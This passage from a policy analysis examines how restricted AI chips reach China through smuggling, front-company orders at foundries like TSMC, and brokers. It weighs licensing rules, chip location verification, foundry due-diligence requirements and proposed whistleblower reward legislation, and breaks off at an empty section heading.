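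There is therefore good evidence for the imports and the low count, and some evidence that Megaspeed obstructed inspectors. The claim that the missing chips reached China is still a suspicion.

The case became famous in November for another reason. Jensen Huang briefly lost his job after admitting to affairs, including one with Alice Huang. This bears on diversion only if it led Nvidia to overlook warning signs about a major buyer. He told senators that he had given her no sensitive information and that the relationship had raised "no red flags." McGuire thinks the hearings revealed a massive compliance failure at Nvidia, but leaves it to investigators to determine what the company knew.

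### Brokers and buyers in China

Once a server is in China, American officials have few ways to find it, and dealers there can sell it openly. But Chinese public institutions publish their purchases. In the September 2026 C4ADS investigation, Kondi found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry.

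C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, bought four A100s from a supplier that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. It also reports that Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely, but had not yet awarded the contract. The chips were often a small part of large orders involving many products and vendors, which makes them hard for American regulators to spot.

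These purchases do not prove recent smuggling. Chinese companies could legally import A100s until October 2022 and A800s until October 2023, so some of the chips may have been in the country for years. Even if smugglers brought in all 56, that is fewer chips than one rack of Blackwells holds.

Kondi's trade data are better evidence of movement across borders. They show 50 shipments of restricted GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or an average of $268,000 each, about the price of one server with eight H100s. The total is about 0.5% of what Company-1 allegedly bought. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the documents named. Still, the data mostly show how small buyers get chips. A firm that lost access to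 a cluster in Johor would need an operation closer in scale to the Supermicro scheme.

The Ministry of State Security could help with that. For their November 21 New York Times report on its chip campaign, which Faisal summarizes, Chris Buckley and Julian E. Barnes interviewed current and former officials in Asia, Europe and the United States. The team that the minister, Chen Yixin, created helps companies get chips and collects intelligence on the industry's supply chains. The officials said the ministry readily uses businesses as cover and runs some people as assets without directly telling them whom they work for.

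Interviews with officials are weaker evidence than shipping records, and they do not show how many chips the team has moved. US officials also say that the ministry worked with Alice Huang to spy on Jensen Huang. China calls the espionage claims "pure fabrication," and Jensen Huang testified that he did not believe she was a spy. But if the general account is right, some front companies have a backer that does not need to make a profit. These companies may keep operating even if higher costs and thinner margins would drive an ordinary broker out of the trade.

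### Export licenses for five countries

Until November, an American exporter could ship Blackwell chips to a data center in Malaysia without a license if the exporter itself concluded that the owner was not Chinese. The November rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, so BIS now reviews the buyer before the chips leave.

This licensing requirement would have been a serious obstacle for Megaspeed. A licensing officer in 2024 would have seen a year-old company with almost no money ordering billions of dollars of hardware, and could have asked where the funds and customers came from. Someone outside Supermicro would also have seen Company-1's orders, if Company-1 was in one of the five countries.

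Morrison Foerster notes that the license requirement also applies to transfers within each country. This could matter as much as the control on imports. If a Malaysian company sells its servers to a local broker without a license, the sale itself is a violation, so prosecutors don't have to trace the servers to China to prove their case.

The requirement exempts American companies. They are probably safer buyers on average, because US prosecutors can easily bring cases against them, but the defendants in the largest case worked for an American company.

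Licensing will do little about small shipments, because a trader willing to mislabel servers will not apply for a license to export them. It also delays honest operators, who must wait for an agency with few staff to read their applications. People in Malaysia's data center industry were already nervous before the rule came out. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that, according to bankers, about half of the financing deals for planned projects had stalled.

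Southeast Asian governments have reasons to cooperate anyway. Malaysian police have been investigating alleged diversion since April 2025, according to AsiaOne's *A secret transit hub for Nvidia AI chips?* (2026). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has said he does not want companies to use his country to get around American controls. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* also reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, which would hold about 7,300 chips if each had eight.

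#### Whether smuggling will move

Pilz predicts that smuggling will shift to Japan, Taiwan and Europe, where exporters still judge for themselves whether a buyer is Chinese, much as they did in Malaysia before November. These places also import so many servers that another large order attracts little attention.

Some smuggling seems very likely to move to other countries, because brokers already use several. India is worth watching because it was on the routes that C4ADS traced and is not one of the five countries. But a broker in Johor who moved to Osaka or Rotterdam would have to replace warehouses, freight agents and perhaps a cooperative data center operator. Japan, Taiwan and the European Union also have export controls and experienced customs services. A dealer who ships one server at a time can move much faster than a network that moves billions of dollars of servers, which could need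 many months to rebuild. Firms that have lost access to rented chips may be looking for replacements during those months.

BIS could keep adding countries as smugglers move. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have made this unnecessary with a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS rescinded most of it in the same document that imposed the five-country requirement. Worldwide licensing would leave smugglers fewer places to go, but it would also delay sales to many legitimate buyers in allied countries.

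### Location verification

The Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025, is meant to establish a chip's actual location, which may differ from the destination on its export license. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, under the draft, the location check could use facility inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip itself.

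An attestation is a signed promise, and a company that lies about its customers will also lie about its chips. Inspections are better, but Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's data centers and the dispute over Megaspeed's chips still continued for more than a year. Only signals from the chips would give investigators a kind of evidence they lacked in that case.

The usual design for such signals relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the computer measures the delay. If *t* is the time for the round trip and *v* is the speed of a signal in optical fiber, about 200 kilometers per millisecond, then the chip's distance *d* must satisfy:

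*d* ≤ *vt* / 2

If a computer in Singapore sends a signal to a chip and gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometers away. It could be in Johor but not in China, whose nearest territory is well over 1,000 kilometers from Singapore. The method does not need GPS, and a smuggler cannot make a signal travel faster than light.

A slow answer is much weaker evidence of a chip's location, because congested networks and indirect cables add delay. A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to answer could be in Shenzhen, or in Johor on a bad connection. The trusted computers therefore have to be close to the chips, which becomes harder if smuggling moves to Taiwan. The Chinese coast is less than 200 kilometers from Taipei, so a trusted computer in Taipei would need an answer in under 2 milliseconds to rule out the mainland.

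A chip that is still in its box cannot respond to a location ping. If servers often wait months to be installed, an operator with thousands of unresponsive chips would have an innocent explanation for a while, but inspectors would at least know which boxes to open. The system also depends on how well Nvidia protects the secret keys, and it would not help with most chips already in use unless Nvidia could add the function through software. A ping also cannot enforce the limits on remote access, because a chip's location does not show who is using it.

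In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives said otherwise in private. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes him recalling their response as "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

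Nvidia has publicly objected on security grounds, arguing in August 2025 that chips should have no backdoors or kill switches because hackers could exploit them. This is a strong argument against remote shutdown, but a weaker one against a chip that only responds to a timed query. Still, any new function that responds to outsiders needs careful design, and foreign customers may dislike it whatever it does.

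The Chip Security Act has moved quickly since the hearing and will probably become law as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Senator Tim Scott, whose approval was the last one needed, agreed on December 3 to attach three export-control bills to the defense bill. By December 8 the House's version included the Chip Security Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the package within days. The Remote Access Security Act is not one of the three bills.

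### Know-your-customer checks

The November rule's ownership checks build on older duties. C4ADS points out that BIS already expected exporters to trace chips to their final users and had published warning signs for resellers. C4ADS wants checks on intermediaries to be stronger and consistently enforced.

Ownership is often the hardest thing to verify. A supplier that looked up Megaspeed's parent after the transfer would have found a Singapore company. Kondi traced the ownership much further and concluded only that the people behind it may have ties to China. A sales department with a week to approve an order is unlikely to find out more.

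Questions about money and electricity are easier to answer, and the answers are harder to fake. A supplier could have asked how a company with $5.7 million in cash would pay for billions of dollars of chips. A truthful answer would have mentioned Alibaba, which was a lawful customer then but whose involvement would now require a license. The supplier could also have asked where the chips would run. Megaspeed's Malaysian unit leased 18 megawatts from DayOne, a large data center operator, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). That is enough for about 9,000 B200s. Megaspeed had other sites, but anyone who added up the power in all of its leases could have calculated the most chips it could run and compared that with the 136,000 it had imported.

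Landlords and banks are therefore well placed to notice diversion. A landlord knows how much power a tenant uses, and a bank that lends against servers has good reason to check that they still exist. Yet DayOne began telling its lenders that it was cutting ties only on November 24, just after BIS put Megaspeed's unit on the Entity List. Until then, the tenant was paying and had no finding against it. Duties on cloud providers and resellers will run into the same conflict of interest, because a company that questions a customer stands to lose the sale. BIS could reduce the conflict by requiring power contracts and installation records in every large license application. An applicant who gave false information would then be lying to the government, and BIS could check the application against the records of a utility or landlord that had no part in the sale.

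## Making chips through front companies

In proxy fabrication, a restricted Chinese firm designs its own AI chip and has another company order it from a foreign foundry. The foundry believes it is serving an ordinary customer, but the chips go to the restricted firm. Inspectors who count Nvidia's chips will not find these chips, because Nvidia did not make them. BIS claims authority over chips made this way, as it does over Nvidia chips made in Taiwan, because the foundry uses American technology.

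Smugglers divert finished chips, which they can seek from many resellers. An order placed through a front company creates new chips, possibly millions of them, but only a few foundries outside China can make them, chiefly TSMC and Samsung. If one of these foundries fills such an order by mistake, it can supply more compute than years of smuggling.

### The Huawei case

TSMC manufactured Huawei's chips until 2020, when new US rules barred it from doing so. In 2023 and 2024, the Chinese chip designer Sophgo ordered large numbers of dies from TSMC. A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits, and a packaging company later mounts it in the finished chip. According to the House Select Committee on China, Sophgo ordered nearly three million dies as if for its own products and diverted them to Huawei, which used them in its Ascend 910B processor. Sophgo has denied doing business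 with Huawei.

TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to see how they are made, found in October 2024 that TSMC appeared to have manufactured part of an Ascend processor. It told TSMC, which reported the matter to US authorities (Grunewald 2025, *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*) and stopped supplying Sophgo (GZERO Media, *The US tells TSMC to cut off China*). Examining one processor was enough to expose the scheme, though TSMC had shipped millions of dies by then. Finding one smuggled server, by contrast, reveals little about the others.

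The Commerce Department responded by ordering TSMC in November 2024 to stop sending its other Chinese customers AI chips made with 7-nanometer or more advanced processes, according to Reuters' *US orders Taiwan Semiconductor to stop advanced chip shipments to China* (2024). (The number names a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers mean denser circuits.) *Further Chip Restrictions on China* reported that Alibaba and Baidu were among the customers TSMC notified. In January 2025, BIS added Sophgo and 15 other organizations to the Entity List.

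TSMC does not seem to have paid a penalty. Grunewald cites a Reuters report that TSMC could face a fine of more than $1 billion, and in 2026 the Select Committee still called that penalty "potential." The legal maximum is twice the transaction's value, so if $1 billion is that maximum, TSMC sold the dies for about $500 million, or roughly $170 each. The fine would be less than 1% of TSMC's annual sales.

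For that money, Huawei got a large amount of compute. Its more powerful model, the Ascend 910C, contains two dies, and Grunewald reports that TSMC made enough dies for over a million 910Cs. On paper, a 910C has about three quarters of an H100's arithmetic speed, so a million of them equal about 750,000 H100s. That is more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled into China through 2025, which is 660,000 H100-equivalents.

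The 750,000 is also more than the roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents that Huawei's two main Ascend models contribute to ChinaTalk's count of Chinese-made chips, so in principle all of those Ascends could contain dies from Taiwan. The real share is probably lower, because SMIC, China's leading foundry, also makes Ascend dies. But the Select Committee cites an October 2025 analysis that found stockpiled foreign components in all known teardowns of Huawei's AI chips. China's domestic production may therefore be much weaker than the number of Ascends suggests.

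### The foundry due diligence rule

Before 2025, foundries relied heavily on what customers told them about a chip. In October 2023, BIS advised foundries to be suspicious of any design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor in most AI chips. But BIS (2025) acknowledged that chips with fewer transistors can also exceed the performance limits. Contracts may forbid a foundry from studying a customer's design, and even a foundry that sees the design may struggle to work out how fast the chip will be. A customer can also order modest dies and have another company package them into a powerful chip.

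The foundry due diligence rule, in effect since January 16, 2025, shifted the burden of proof. A foundry or packaging company that wants to export a processor made with a 16-nanometer or more advanced process must presume that it is a restricted data-center chip. The presumption falls away if one of these conditions applies:

- BIS has approved the chip's designer, or the designer counts as "authorized." The approved list began with 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. Authorized designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or a listed country, usually a US ally, and have no Chinese parent. They must also give the foundry information about themselves, which it reports to BIS every quarter.
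- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

The foundry does not count the transistors. It estimates their number *N* from the die's area *A* and the density *D*, which is how many transistors the process can fit into a square millimeter:

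*N* = *D* × *A*

The foundry knows both numbers, so it does not have to trust the customer. TSMC's 7-nanometer process fits about 90 million transistors into a square millimeter, so a die reaches the 30 billion limit at about 330 square millimeters. That is 40% the size of Nvidia's A100, which TSMC makes with the same generation of technology. Huawei's die was almost certainly bigger than that, since the Ascend 910B is about as fast as an A100. Under this rule, TSMC would have needed a license to fill Sophgo's order.

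TSMC applied the rule quickly. It told many Chinese designers that from January 31, 2025, it would stop shipping chips at 16 nanometers and below unless an approved company packaged them, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts 14/16nm Chip Shipments to Chinese IC Firms* (2025). Some designers were expected to move 14-nanometer orders to SMIC, according to the headline of DIGITIMES's *Chinese IC firms may shift 14nm orders to SMIC*.

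The Select Committee considered the transistor limit a loophole. It argued that a Chinese designer could stay just below the limit, leave out HBM and still get an AI chip whose performance exceeded the export limits. It is also sometimes unclear whether a chip is restricted. The committee mentioned a dispute over how to classify the S60, an AI chip that TSMC made for the Chinese designer Enflame.

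Another weakness concerned dies that a foundry ships to customers outside China. The presumption makes a chip restricted, but whether it needs a license depends on its destination. The worldwide license requirement was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS no longer enforced. In August 2026 the Select Committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, warned BIS that foundries might conclude they could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks. Although he noted in his letter, in the House Select Committee on China's *AI Chipmaker End-User Restrictions Undermined by Loopholes* (2026), that many companies already followed the stricter interpretation, a front company needs only one foundry that does not.

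### The changes in 2026

Under the original rule, designers in Taiwan and the listed countries could be authorized without applying until April 13, 2026. After that, only designers that had applied would count as authorized, and only for 180 days. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31, 2026, to give designers more time to apply and BIS more time to process applications.

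The November rule, best known for its restrictions on data centers, also made the presumption harder to overcome. The Bureau of Industry and Security removed some of the ways to do so for designers in places where advanced AI chips need a license. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and it also applies if a designer's ultimate parent is headquartered in such a place.

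| Designer | What could lift the presumption before November 19 | What can lift it now |
|---|---|---|
| On the approved list | Its approval | Its approval |
| In Taiwan or a listed country, with no Chinese parent | Authorized status or a low transistor count | The same, but after December 31 authorized status lasts only 180 days after applying |
| In China or with a Chinese parent | A low transistor count | In most cases nothing, so the foundry needs a license |

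TSMC's reaction suggests that the November change matters greatly to Chinese designers. TSMC has halted affected orders at 16 nanometers and below for customers without a license, according to *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. These customers may generally use only the older 28- and 40-nanometer processes, and only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging. One source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometer process until November 19.

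TSMC also told its staff to look more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes, including when an order comes through an intermediary in Taiwan, Japan or Europe. These checks matter more against front companies than the ban on openly Chinese orders does, because front companies hide their connection to China.

The December 31 deadline may therefore do more against front companies than the November change. Until then, a designer in Tokyo with a hidden Chinese backer can count as authorized without BIS's approval. If it applies for approval on the last day, it keeps that status until June 29, 2027. That could be long enough to receive a first large shipment if its design is already finished. The foundry would have to report the order to BIS, but BIS staff would have to notice that something was wrong. After its status expired, the company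 could still order chips below the transistor limit.

### The STOP Shells Act

The Select Committee also wants Congress to pass the STOP Shells Act (*Suppressing Tactics of Prohibited Shells Act*). The bill would make BIS apply its license requirements to any company at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by organizations on the Entity List or a similar list of military users. Representatives Keith Self, a Republican, and Ed Case, a Democrat, introduced it on July 17, 2025. Congress's entry for the bill lists no action since its referral to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that day. It is not one of the three export-control bills in the defense package, and it will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

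BIS adopted the same ownership test for the Entity List in September 2025, in *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*. China responded with its restrictions on rare earths. After the two governments agreed to a truce, BIS suspended the rule from November 10, 2025, until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). If the suspension ends on schedule, the bill would mainly make an existing rule harder to withdraw.

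In either case, the bill would do little to stop restricted firms from having chips made through front companies. The 2023 license requirement for advanced chips already covers Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, listed or not, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains. The bill probably would not have stopped Sophgo either, because Huawei is not known to have owned it, and a restricted firm that wants to hide behind another company has good reason to keep its stake below half.

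### Whether lost rentals would push firms this way

A developer that loses its rented cluster in February 2027 needs replacement chips within months. Designing an AI chip usually takes two or three years. A foundry then takes several months to make it, and engineers must build servers and adapt their software. A developer that started now would probably get its first chips in 2029 or later, while a smuggler might deliver a server within weeks.

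Most firms that rent chips also have no design to send to a foundry. Alibaba is the main exception, since it designs chips and rents a lot of compute in Southeast Asia. In theory, it could have a front company order chips made from a finished design. But if TSMC has made the chip before, it can compare the new order with the old one. Moving the design to Samsung would take a lot of work because each foundry's process is different. Alibaba would also risk its lawful access to American chips.

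#### Memory

A firm that deceived a foundry would get only the processor dies and would still need HBM, which the foundry does not make. BIS has restricted HBM exports to China since December 2024, and the Select Committee reports that all three major suppliers expected demand to exceed supply in 2026. The committee also cites an estimate that China's own 2026 HBM output is enough for about 275,000 Ascend 910Cs, or about 206,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than a quarter of the roughly 900,000 that Chinese firms could lose, and Huawei needs the same memory for the dies that SMIC makes.

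A second order of three million dies would be enough for 1.5 million 910Cs. At the 2026 rate, China would need more than five years to make the memory for them. A front company could also try to buy foreign HBM, but it would then have to deceive a memory maker as well as a foundry.

A designer could instead use ordinary graphics memory, as in the gaming cards some Chinese companies have modified for AI. The chip would be easier to make, but it would be a poor replacement for a rented Blackwell because it would read its memory more slowly, a drawback that matters most for inference.

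The shortage may not last. The committee cites estimates that the United States and its partners made about 3,090 times as much HBM as China in 2025 and would make about 70 times as much in 2026. If Chinese production keeps growing at anywhere near that rate, memory could stop being the main obstacle within a few years.

#### Who might try it

Huawei could get more dies through a front company and sell the finished processors to ByteDance, Tencent or any other firm that had lost its rented chips. Those firms would then not need to design their own. Huawei is already on the Entity List, so it has less to lose than Alibaba, and the Sophgo case suggests that it can use such dies in huge numbers.

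But ending rentals would not change Huawei's motives much, because it has had good reason to want more foreign dies since 2020. Firms that lost their rented chips might pay more for Ascends, which would make another scheme more profitable. They cannot supply the memory Huawei lacks, though, and TSMC would be more suspicious after the Sophgo case.

Smaller Chinese chip designers that lost access to TSMC's 7-nanometer process in November probably have the strongest new incentive to use front companies. They have customers and finished designs but may have no other foundry that can make enough of their chips. If one found a convincing front company early in 2027, it might have chips by the end of the year. However, this incentive comes from the November rule's foundry provisions, so it would exist even if Chinese firms could still rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia.

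Proxy fabrication is therefore unlikely to replace much of the lost compute in 2027. The risk grows from about 2028, as Chinese memory production expands and firms that are starting to design chips today begin to complete them. Regular teardowns would be a cheap way to watch for proxy fabrication. If a laboratory opened a new Ascend and found a die that TSMC or Samsung had made after 2024, that would be strong evidence that a front company had got past the new checks.

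## Paying insiders to report violations

Teardowns expose a front company only after its chips have reached China. Its employees and some of the people who sell, store and ship smuggled servers may know about the scheme from the first order. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would reward these insiders for reporting violations to BIS. A whistleblower whose report led to a fine could receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected.

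### What insiders see

Customs data can show that a server went from Malaysia to China, but not what the seller knew when the order came in. A sales employee may have read the real buyer's instructions, and a warehouse worker may have watched colleagues swap the labels. *The Stop Stealing our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (whistleblower.law, 2026), by a law firm that represents whistleblowers, also lists compliance staff, engineers and resellers as likely sources. The firm would profit from a reward program, but its list is plausible.

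Some insiders come forward anyway. *Issue Brief*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wrote in support of the bill, reports that an anonymous tip led Singapore to arrest three people in early 2025 over $390 million of AI servers.

Large schemes are more exposed to informants because they need more helpers. If *n* people know about a scheme and each independently has a probability *q* of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is:

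1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If each person's chance of reporting, *q*, is 2%, the chance that at least one reports is 10% with five people, 33% with 20 and 64% with 50. At the gray-market prices assumed earlier, the risk of a maximum fine outweighs a smuggler's profit if the chance of paying it exceeds a threshold between one in six and one in four. So even a slight willingness to talk could deter a large operation, provided that reports usually lead to fines. These figures assume that people decide independently, but many helpers are relatives or old colleagues who will keep quiet together. Still, it is hard to move thousands of chips with only a few trusted people.

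### The Senate bill

The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* covers any violation of the export rules that BIS enforces, whether or not it involves chips. Foreigners may report violations and receive awards. The bill excludes federal employees acting within their duties and anyone on the Entity List or two similar government blacklists.

BIS could pay only for "original information," which must come from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis and which BIS must not already know from another source. It cannot come entirely from news reports, hearings or government investigations, unless the whistleblower was their source. Because analysis counts, an outsider who traced a smuggling network through shipping records might also qualify. The whistleblower must volunteer the information before any official asks for it, and swear to it under penalty of perjury.

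BIS would choose the percentage according to how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was. The Senate set no minimum fine, so even a small case could produce an award. People who learned of a violation through compliance or audit work generally cannot collect, and neither can those who got their information by committing a crime. Both groups become eligible if one of these exceptions applies:

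- they reasonably believed that reporting was necessary to prevent significant financial harm;
- they reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation;
- at least 120 days have passed since they told their supervisor or a senior compliance or legal officer.

Whistleblowers can report anonymously, including through a lawyer, but BIS may require their names before it pays. Employers may not fire, demote or harass them for reporting. A whistleblower who suffers retaliation can sue in federal court for reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs.

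BIS would have 120 days after the bill became law to open the program and a secure website for reports. It would then have 60 days to decide whether each report was credible and, if so, start a formal investigation. It would have to update the whistleblower at least every 90 days, though it could leave out anything that might compromise the case.

A new Export Compliance Accountability Fund would pay the awards out of fines from cases that whistleblowers made possible. The fund could also cover the cost of running the program and investigating reports. Once BIS had paid all outstanding awards, it could spend the fund's money on other enforcement. Any money left at the end of the year, except what was set aside for expected awards, would go to the Treasury.

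### The House version and the bill's prospects

The U.S. House's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which Representative Tom Kean introduced in late 2025, has the same basic design but is more generous to whistleblowers in several ways. The table shows the bill as introduced, before a House committee amended it.

| | Senate, as passed | House, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Award | BIS "may" pay | BIS "shall" pay |
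| Minimum fine | None | More than $1 million |
| Cases that other US agencies bring using the same information | No provision for awards | Awards at BIS's discretion |
| Joint reports | Equal shares | BIS decides the shares |
| Employees who have told only their employer | Protection uncertain | Protected |
| Money the fund keeps each year | Only enough for expected awards | At least $100 million |

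The difference between "may" and "shall" matters most. Under the Senate bill, BIS "may" pay an insider whose information leads to a fine, so it could collect the fine and pay nothing. Someone who risks a career to report a violation would want to know that BIS has to pay.

The Senate bill also gives weaker protection to employees who first tell their boss. It prohibits retaliation for reporting to an employer, but it defines a whistleblower as someone who has given information to the government. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that a law with similar wording, which created the Securities and Exchange Commission's reward program, did not protect an employee who had complained only internally. The House bill explicitly protects such employees.

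Few lawmakers oppose the idea. In July 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee voted to urge BIS to create a reward program for reports of illegal chip exports (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Kean's bill, with amendments, by 43 votes to 1 on April 22, 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). The Congressional Record shows that the Senate passed its version without objection. The House then held that version "at the desk" instead of sending it to a committee.

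Kean filed another version with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June as an amendment. But *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes three chip measures in the December 8 text of the defense bill, and the program is not one of them. The proposal will lapse unless Congress passes it by January 3, 2027. Even if it became law that day, BIS would have until early May to open the program, more than two months after many Chinese firms start losing their rented chips.

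### The Securities and Exchange Commission's program

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, runs the program that the bill copies. Congress created the program in 2010, after the financial crisis. Grunewald of IAPS describes one of its best-known cases, in which insiders reported that the brokerage Merrill Lynch was using billions of dollars of customers' money for its own trading. Merrill admitted wrongdoing and paid $415 million in 2016, and the SEC later awarded three whistleblowers $83 million, or 20% of the settlement.

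By mid-2025 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to whistleblowers. Since awards cannot exceed 30% of the penalties, the penalties must have totaled at least $7.3 billion. IAPS gives a lower figure, over $6 billion in the past decade, which may be older or cover fewer cases. Reports have come from more than 130 countries. Most people who report receive nothing. In the 2023 fiscal year, the SEC received more than 18,000 tips and made awards to 68 people.

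The SEC might have caught some violators without help, so large awards do not prove that the program reduced crime. Grunewald says the program's effect on violations is understudied, but cites research suggesting that it reduced fraud in financial reports, deterred insider trading and led companies to strengthen compliance.

The SEC program's success should carry over best to big American server makers, which keep detailed records and can pay fines. It is weaker evidence that rewards would work against small brokers. A bank that breaks securities law usually pays its fine because it wants to stay in business in the United States, but a broker in Malaysia can close one company and open another. The SEC must pay a whistleblower who meets the conditions, so the House bill follows the SEC program more closely on this point.

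### What existing rewards cover

An insider who reports smuggled chips today may qualify for an award from FinCEN, a Treasury Department agency that fights money laundering. FinCEN's program also covers sanctions violations, and BIS has encouraged people who know about export violations to use it. But according to IAPS, an award requires action by the Treasury or Justice Department, so a BIS fine alone is not enough. A seller who ships servers to a prohibited buyer and is paid by ordinary bank transfer may have broken only the export rules, so reporting that seller might not earn an award.

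Until 2018, BIS enforced export controls mainly under an emergency powers law that FinCEN's program now covers. Whistleblower.law notes that export control cases are now based on a separate law, the Export Control Reform Act, leaving a gap in the program's coverage that the new bill would close.

Another model is the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue companies that defraud the government and gives those citizens part of the money recovered. These suits produced about 90% of the $2.2 billion recovered under the act in 2022, according to Grunewald. A similar law for export controls would let insiders go to court even if BIS was too busy to investigate. But a federal judge in Florida ruled private suits under the act unconstitutional in 2024, and the government urged an appeals court to overturn the decision.

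### What a $50 million sale could pay

Suppose a company illegally sells $50 million of servers to a Chinese buyer. BIS can fine it up to twice the value of the transaction, or $100 million. If *F* is the fine, *c* the share that BIS collects and *a* the whistleblower's percentage, the award is:

award = *a* × *c* × *F*

If BIS imposes the maximum and collects half, it receives $50 million and the whistleblower gets between $5 million and $15 million.

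A maximum fine is unlikely. In 2023 BIS fined the hard drive maker Seagate $300 million for selling about $1.1 billion of drives to Huawei. The fine was 27% of the value of the sales. At that rate, the fine for $50 million in sales would be about $14 million. IAPS finds that all civil and criminal export penalties totaled $29 million in the median year since 2011, so a single $100 million fine would exceed the penalties from three typical years combined.

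| Outcome | BIS collects | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine, paid in full | $100 million | $10 million to $30 million |
| Maximum fine, half paid | $50 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Fine at Seagate's rate, paid in full | $14 million | $1.4 million to $4.2 million |
| Maximum fine on a shell company with $500,000 left | $500,000 | $50,000 to $150,000 |

Whether these sums are enough depends on what the insider would lose. A sales manager at an American server maker might earn $250,000 a year and expect a $500,000 commission on this deal. If reporting it ended her career and cost her the commission and ten years' pay, she would lose $3 million. A 20% share of a fully paid maximum fine is $20 million, so reporting makes financial sense if she has more than a 15% chance of getting it. But 20% of the Seagate-sized fine is $2.8 million, so she would lose money even if she were certain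 to get the award.

A warehouse supervisor in Malaysia who earns $15,000 a year would lose $150,000 in wages over ten years. For him, reporting would be worth the risk if he had just over a 5% chance of receiving the same $2.8 million. Awards should therefore tempt low-paid workers the most, but many of them work for companies that will never pay a large fine. If the supervisor's employer has only $500,000 left to pay a fine, his 20% share would be $100,000, which is less than the wages he would lose.

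The smuggler can also bribe insiders to stay quiet. At 1.5 times the list price, the servers sell for $75 million, which leaves up to $25 million for profit, expenses and bribes. That could easily cover a bribe for one supervisor, but bribing everyone who knows about a large scheme would be expensive, and any of them could still report it later. Insiders also take a risk by staying quiet, since anyone who knowingly helps can face up to 20 years in an American prison.

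### Violators who cannot pay

Grunewald considers foreign companies the most important concern about the program and the hardest to predict. BIS may need another government's help to collect from a reseller in Singapore, and the reseller may have too little money anyway. If insiders expect this, they will not bother to report.

Supporters reply that many of the relevant companies are large and have American headquarters, customers or bank accounts. This is a good answer for server makers and major distributors. In the Supermicro case, the servers allegedly came from a large American company. The answer is weaker for the brokers who carry chips into China, and some of the most useful informants work for those brokers.

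An insider might also receive less for reporting a shipment before it leaves than after. If a warehouse worker reports a $50 million shipment in time, the government may seize the servers, which is better than fining the seller after the servers have reached China. The Senate bill says the program should reward reports that lead to forfeited property, but it calculates awards only from fines. BIS could still fine an attempted violation, but if the seller was a shell company that couldn't pay, the worker would receive almost nothing. An award of 10% of the forfeited property's value would give him $5 million.

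Criminal prosecutions create a similar problem. The Justice Department has led the biggest smuggling investigations, and it seeks prison sentences and forfeiture more than large fines. Criminal fines under the Export Control Reform Act cannot exceed $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000 per violation. IAPS notes that the fund may not receive criminal fines at all. The House bill at least allows an award when another agency uses the information.

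### Informants abroad

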